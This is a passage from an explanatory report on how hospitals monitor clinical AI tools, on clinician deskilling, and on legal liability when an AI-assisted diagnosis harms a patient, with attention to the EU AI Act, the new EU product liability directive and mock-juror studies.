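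- A protocol for making them, including the data, the tests, the results that would block an update, and the way it will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The plan for a sepsis tool might let the manufacturer release a retrained model only if its sensitivity on a fixed set of test patients stays above 78%. Extending a tool for adults to children would normally need a new submission, because it changes the intended use.

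These plans let a manufacturer correct drift sooner, but the FDA reviews the method for updating the system, not the result of each update. The hospital should therefore test the system again after an authorized update, especially since a new version can shift the scores, as happened with the mammography AI in Norway.

Raz and colleagues report that the cost of retesting almost always leads manufacturers and hospitals to avoid retraining. Doctors then act as unofficial quality testers who learn where the tool raises too many alerts and use it selectively. The article is a perspective that draws partly on unfinished fieldwork, so "almost always" is stronger than its evidence. But if doctors do work this way, the hospital should collect what they learn so that new colleagues don't have to discover the same faults themselves.

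### What regulators and accreditors expect

The EU AI Act divides the work between the two parties. Once its high-risk rules apply to medical devices, Article 26 will require the deployer, here the hospital, to:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
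- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- inform the manufacturer and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk
- report serious incidents immediately.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. European device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products and report serious incidents. For hospitals, the Act's main addition is a clear duty to suspend use. The Act does not specify how large a decline in performance counts as a risk, so a hospital in the monitoring example would still have to decide whether to act after one month or four.

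American law requires less of hospitals. They must tell the manufacturer when a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and they must also report such deaths to the FDA. This works poorly for a sepsis alert because when the tool fails to flag a patient who then dies, staff see a death from sepsis and may never think of the missing alert. To find these cases, the patient-safety office would have to compare sepsis deaths with the alert logs.

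In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. It recommends closer monitoring for tools with more influence on patient care, and confidential reporting so that hospitals can learn from one another's incidents.

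HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the Joint Commission followed this in June 2026 with a certification for hospitals, also voluntary. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring of safety performance, and transparency and training. Certification could give a hospital's AI committee a stronger case for staff and money, but hospitals that already monitor their tools are probably the most likely to apply.

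*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that American and European regulators call for monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, and that many health systems lack the equipment and expertise to monitor routinely.

### How many hospitals test their tools

Healthcare Dive reports on a *Health Affairs* study of American hospitals in 2023. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The national hospital survey for 2024 found higher figures among hospitals that used predictive AI:

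| Type of check | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year. Only 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system.

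These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch their tools. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, and those with something to report may have been more willing to respond. A single check of one year's alerts could also count as monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) claims that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. That could be true even if most hospitals monitor at least one tool, because the survey counts hospitals, not tools.

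Three-quarters of the hospitals surveyed named more than one group as accountable for evaluating the models, and a quarter named four. Several groups may catch more faults than one, but only if they have agreed which of them can switch the tool off.

### Whether clinicians keep their skills

Clinicians change along with the software, and they may lose skills they leave to AI. The best-known evidence for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

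Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps during colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI during the three months before its introduction and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

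| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors. They suggest that doctors who had become used to AI were less focused and motivated when they worked without it.

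Other changes could have had the same effect. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. This 3-point difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if something besides lost skill had lowered detection for everyone. A control group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

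Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. A change in attention seems more likely, and it might be easier to reverse. *From model failure to system harm* reports that doctors respond less to computer prompts as the prompts accumulate over a series of colonoscopies. But this concerns how doctors use the AI and does not show what they can do without it.

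Researchers and educators have proposed several ways to keep skills:

- Regular work without AI, on real cases or in simulation, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.
- An unaided first judgement on some cases, followed by feedback on the correct answer.
- Training that teaches students to do a task themselves before they rely on AI for it. Otherwise they may never acquire the skill, a problem that some educators call "never-skilling".
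- Measurement of how clinicians perform without AI, starting before the tool arrives.

If AI helps doctors find adenomas, patients lose that help on days when doctors are tested without it, so simulation or recorded cases would be fairer where they are realistic enough. Measuring individual doctors is also slow. Over 50 unaided colonoscopies, a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4% is less than one standard error, so a hospital would have to combine results from many doctors or wait a long time. Staff may also object to being monitored. Schönfelder and colleagues note that employees' representatives in Germany have a say when an employer introduces systems that track behaviour or performance.

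A hospital using a sepsis tool can check whether staff have become less vigilant without withholding any alerts. It can track how long patients with sepsis wait for antibiotics when the tool fails to flag them. If these patients begin to wait longer after the tool is introduced, staff may have started to rely on the alert to tell them who is ill. The hospital would need to check that the missed cases had not become harder to recognize.

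## Who answers when a patient is harmed

A patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can be disastrous if the brain is bleeding, so a radiologist checks a CT scan with the help of an AI. The scan shows a small bleed, but the radiologist reports none. The patient gets the drug, and the bleeding causes permanent brain damage.

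A bleed can go undiagnosed and harm a patient because the AI missed it and the radiologist accepted the AI's answer, or because the AI flagged it and the radiologist overruled the AI. The injury is the same in both cases, but the people who contributed to it had different chances to prevent it.

### Four senses of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four meanings of "responsible", building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

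| Sense | Question | In the case of the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who or what contributed to the harm? | The radiologist's report, and perhaps the AI's output and the hospital's choice of tool |
| Role | Who had the task of preventing it? | The radiologist had to read the scan, and the hospital had to check that the AI worked on its scanners |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Anyone who could have acted differently, could have foreseen the harm and fell short of proper care |
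| Liability | Who owes compensation? | Anyone who meets the conditions of a particular law |

Many factors can count as causes of a harm, because each only has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce it. When the AI misses the bleed, its output is a cause if an alert would have made the radiologist look again. But software cannot owe money, because it is not a legal person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot deserve blame either, because it cannot choose to act differently. Investigators therefore must also examine the people and organizations behind the software.

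A person can cause harm, or owe compensation for it, without deserving blame. If nobody told the radiologist that the AI often misses bleeds on images from one make of scanner, the radiologist is not to blame for not knowing. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if the managers did nothing wrong.

Porter and colleagues also say that, to be assigned fairly, a task should be clear, achievable, suited to the context and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital that tells radiologists to check every AI result carefully and also to read a head scan every two minutes has given them conflicting duties. *What's my role?* (2024) lists further failures, in which a task is assigned to nobody, to two parties, or to someone who isn't told. For example, after a hospital replaces its scanner, the AI may never be retested if the hospital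 and the manufacturer each expect the other to do it.

The framework helps identify who was involved, but not how to divide blame or money between them. Porter and colleagues demonstrate it on an invented collision between two ships, so its value in a real medical dispute is still unclear.

### An accepted miss and an overruled alert

Each party controlled something in both versions of the case:

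| | The radiologist accepts the AI's miss | The radiologist overrules a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The training and test scans, the alert threshold, and the warnings about bleeds the AI tends to miss | The false-alarm rate, and how clearly the alert marks the bleed |
| Hospital | Local validation, retesting after a scanner change, and the time allowed for each scan | Training, staffing, and the procedure for disagreements with the AI |
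| Radiologist | How carefully to read the scan, whatever the AI reports | Whether to re-examine the marked area, ask a colleague or delay the report |

Under American negligence law, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. For the radiologist, the main question is whether a reasonably careful radiologist would have reported the bleed. If the AI also missed it, that is not a complete defence, because the radiologist's job was to read the scan. But if the bleed was so faint that careful radiologists often miss it, the radiologist may not have been negligent.

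The hospital may owe compensation for an employed radiologist's negligence or for its own, such as never testing the AI after installing a new scanner. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, and a hospital's liability for their negligence is less certain.

A claim against the manufacturer would normally allege that the product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. The miss alone doesn't prove either. If the label gives a sensitivity of 90%, the manufacturer has told buyers to expect the product to miss about one bleed in ten. The patient would need further evidence, such as much lower sensitivity on this kind of scan or a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have used.

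The manufacturer has other defences. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In many states, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the clinician. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. This protection generally doesn't cover devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which most medical AI has used.

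When the radiologist overrules a correct alert, a claim against the manufacturer is much weaker because the AI worked as intended. The patient could still argue that constant false alarms had taught radiologists to ignore it. The radiologist is the obvious defendant, and the hospital's records show that the software found the bleed. Overruling the AI is not negligent in itself, since a radiologist who never did so would add nothing. But the patient's lawyer will ask why the radiologist ignored a warning that proved right.

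The standard of care may also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, but that physicians might one day be negligent for failing to use an accurate tool. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* raises a similar problem in England, where courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way. That question is hard to answer while professionals are still deciding how to use AI.

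### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure despite having had little power to prevent it. The title compares the operator, who shields the machine from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading made the operators think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Less attention went to the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, or to the designers whose control room did not show the operators what they most needed to know.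 Elish finds a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board.

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to medical negligence. Its example is software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician can accept the recommendation or replace it, but may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. A clinician who accepts bad advice that harms the patient may be liable for a fault that other people built into the software.

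Patients will probably sue the clinician rather than the developer because it is easier. To win against the developer, a patient has to find the defect, prove it and pay experts to explain it. In England and Wales, software sold without hardware may not count as a product under the 1987 law on product liability. A claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer, who can afford to pay, is vicariously liable if the patient shows that the clinician was at fault.

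That finding can harm a clinician even when someone else pays. Lawton and colleagues describe clinicians who suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after an incident. In the United States, an insurer that pays a malpractice claim for a physician must report the payment to a national data bank, which hospitals check before allowing the physician to practise there.

The article shares several authors with the framework by Porter and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the theory. Lawton, who leads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink". The article explains why courts could hold clinicians liable for undetectable AI faults, but does not report how often they have done so.

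#### The case for leaving final responsibility with the clinician

The clinician is often the last person able to prevent the harm and may have information the AI lacks. The risk of being sued gives the clinician a reason to look carefully. Patients also benefit from a clear defendant with insurance, since they would otherwise have to investigate a chain of suppliers before making a claim. Physicians are already responsible for how they use blood tests and scanners they did not develop.

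In *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), 66.0% of the American public and 57.3% of physicians thought the physician should be responsible for an error in care delivered with AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the software vendor responsible (43.8% compared with 32.9%). According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

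The argument about incentives works only for faults that a clinician can detect. A radiologist can look at the brain scan and find the bleed without knowing how the AI works, so it is fair to expect a competent reading. A doctor can't check a sepsis score in the same way if the fault is a wrong timestamp on laboratory results. Threatening to sue the doctor would not make that fault easier to see, and people are poor at watching for rare errors even when motivated.

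Negligence law already allows for this in principle, because the standard is what a reasonably careful clinician would have done with the information available. The danger Lawton and colleagues describe comes mostly from how people apply the law. Patients choose the easiest defendant, and a jury that knows about the bleed may find it hard to imagine a careful radiologist missing it.

### What mock jurors decided

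Most malpractice claims settle privately, so researchers have used invented cases to study how jurors might treat AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published one such experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Participants (1,334 adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine) read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and judged whether to side with the patient.

They were more likely to do so when the AI had found the abnormality than when the AI had also missed it. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly finds could be legally worse for radiologists than missing it without AI.

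Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Some were told the false discovery rate (the share of the AI's alerts that are wrong) or the false omission rate (the share of its "normal" results that are wrong). The sepsis alert at the start of this account had a false discovery rate of 69%, which could help a juror understand why a doctor had dismissed one of its warnings. The same tool missed sepsis in 20 of the 740 patients it did not flag, and this false omission rate of 2.7% would help the case of a doctor who had relied on the lack of an alert.

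In a follow-up, the team tested whether the way a radiologist uses the AI affects the verdict. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes the same brain-bleed case as above, with an AI that correctly flagged the scan. The 282 participants read one of two versions:

| What the radiologist did | Participants who found a breach of duty |
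|---|---|
| Read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The difference of 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read the scan once, but the figures work out to 41%. Even when the radiologist read the scan twice, more than half of the participants found against the radiologist.

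The experiment can't separate the effect of looking twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. Either way, the legally safer method may not be the more accurate one. Clinicians who record their own answer first tend to reject more of the AI's advice, including good advice. A hospital that adopted double reading only for its effect on juries could use more of its radiologists' time and, with a strong AI, miss more bleeds.

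#### Advice that departs from standard care

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a concern among legal scholars that physicians who follow unusual AI advice would face more liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of lay juries. Its analysis included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

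Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision:

| AI's advice and physician's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
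|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

The second and third rows show that the AI's support made an unusual treatment look more reasonable to Americans and German physicians. The patient got a nonstandard dose in both rows, but Americans rated that choice 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and German physicians rated it 0.76 points higher. German adults rated the two cases almost the same.

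Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage physicians from using AI. That seems right, but the same results suggest that the law could discourage them from disagreeing with AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have an incentive to go along with the AI because the consequences of being wrong after disagreeing are so severe for them. Patients may then have extra scans and weeks of anxiety because a radiologist was afraid to dismiss a false alarm.

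People may also blame the hospital more. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, participants held hospitals more responsible and were more inclined to complain or sue when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI.

These participants read short descriptions, without rival experts, cross-examination or discussion with other jurors. The experiments are good evidence that AI changes how people judge a physician, but the percentages don't predict how often real patients would win at trial.

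### Europe's new product liability rules

Patients in the European Union will soon have a stronger claim against manufacturers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under both laws, the manufacturer of a defective product owes compensation even if it took reasonable care. The new law explicitly includes software, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's introduction covers developers of AI systems.

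As Chambers explains, a patient must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in three ways:

- Disclosure: once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- Presumed defect: the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
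- Complex products: if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. However, it remains liable for defects it introduces through later updates. A hospital that develops AI for its own use could also count as the manufacturer.

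Disclosure could be the most valuable change for a patient whose radiologist accepted the AI's miss, because the patient could obtain the manufacturer's test results and find out whether the AI was known to miss small bleeds. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the patient. The directive does little for a patient whose radiologist overruled a correct alert, because the product wasn't defective. That patient would have to claim against the radiologist or hospital under national law. A separate EU proposal would have made such claims easier when they involved AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

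The new rules apply to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. National Law Review notes that older products will stay under the 1985 directive, so many AI tools already in hospitals will be outside the new rules. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the new rules into national law. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if their country misses the deadline, they may have to wait for its national law.

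According to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*, patients have three years to sue after they know, or have reason to know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. By contrast, the EU AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. A patient whose cancer an AI system missed might not learn of the error until long after the hospital has deleted the logs.

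### How contracts move the cost

A contract between a hospital and a manufacturer generally can't take away the patient's right to sue either of them, but it can change who ends up paying. Suppose an American patient sues only the hospital and receives $2 million, although the software was mostly at fault. Unless the contract says otherwise, the hospital might recover 60%, or $1.2 million, from the manufacturer. If the contract caps the manufacturer's liability at one year's fee of $100,000, the hospital pays the other $1.9 million.

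Some contract clauses require the hospital to defend the manufacturer against claims, or state that the clinician must verify every output. Ross Koppel and David Kreda warned in *JAMA* in 2009 that suppliers of medical-records software used "hold harmless" clauses to avoid liability even for faults they knew about. Lawton and colleagues note that AI developers may use contracts to stop clinicians from seeking a contribution from them towards damages. The new EU directive prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability to the injured patient, but hospitals and manufacturers can still negotiate how to split much of the cost.

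A clause requiring clinicians to verify every output may also not match how the hospital uses the product. A manufacturer that advertises that its AI halves reading time can't convincingly rely on a promise that radiologists will read each scan as if the AI were not there.

This arrangement is harder to apply to autonomous devices, because no clinician reviews the result. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the retinal screening software LumineticsCore, has said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. In 2019, the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, since they are best placed to manage the risk.

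A developer can more easily promise to accept liability for software that does a narrow task. An insurer can estimate the cost of missed eye disease from the software's measured sensitivity and the number of patients it screens, but would find it much harder to price a chatbot that answers any medical question. Even with such a promise, the clinic would still have to photograph the right patient and arrange the referral, and a small company with neither insurance nor money could pay little compensation.

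### Matching liability to control

Each party could be held liable for the faults it could have prevented. The manufacturer would answer for a bad training set, the hospital for skipping local validation, and the radiologist for a careless reading. This would give each of them a reason to do its part well, but assigning liability this way requires proof of which part failed.

Suppose an AI that should catch 90% of brain bleeds becomes less sensitive because of a faulty update. Nobody can tell from an individual scan whether the AI would have caught the bleed before the update:

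| | No fault | Sensitivity falls to 82% | Sensitivity falls to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds missed per 100 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| Misses due to the fault | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Chance that a particular miss is due to the fault | 0% | 44% | 60% |

Civil courts in the United States usually require a patient to show that the fault more likely than not caused the injury. If sensitivity falls to 82%, no patient can meet this standard, although the update harmed 8 of the 18 patients whose bleeds the AI missed. If it falls to 75%, all 25 patients with missed bleeds meet it, including the 10 whose bleeds the AI would have missed anyway. A manufacturer could therefore nearly double its AI's miss rate without owing anything on this evidence. A court could instead award each patient a share of the damages equal to the probability that the update caused the injury, which is 44% in the first case, but courts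 do this only in limited kinds of cases.

Better records can often replace these probabilities with direct evidence. If the hospital keeps the scan and the manufacturer keeps each version of the software, an expert can run the old version on the same scan. If the old version flags the bleed and the new one doesn't, the update caused the AI's miss. Similar tests could show whether a new scanner caused it.

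To show that the AI's miss led to the injury, however, the patient still has to show that an alert would have changed the radiologist's report, and nobody can repeat the original reading to find out. It would help if radiologists recorded a first judgement before seeing the AI's result. If the record showed that the radiologist had suspected a bleed and then dropped the idea after seeing the result, the AI's influence would be plain. But the same record could embarrass the radiologist in court, so radiologists may be reluctant to keep one.

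Compensation could also come from a shared fund. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for clinicians and developers to pool the risk through insurance. Compensation would no longer depend on identifying which stage failed. Since the 1970s, New Zealand has gone further by compensating many treatment injuries without proof of fault. A fund does less to prevent future injuries, though, unless manufacturers and hospitals with worse records pay higher premiums. To set those premiums, an insurer would still have to work out who caused the injuries, but it could use hundreds of cases instead of one.

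The simplest arrangement for patients would be to claim the whole loss from the hospital, which could then recover a share from the manufacturer. The hospital chose the tool, holds many of the records and can investigate more easily than an injured patient. It would also have a strong reason to ask for test results and logs before signing a contract. But the arrangement would be fair only if manufacturers could not use contracts to avoid paying their share. Otherwise a small hospital with little bargaining power would pay for faults in software it could not inspect.
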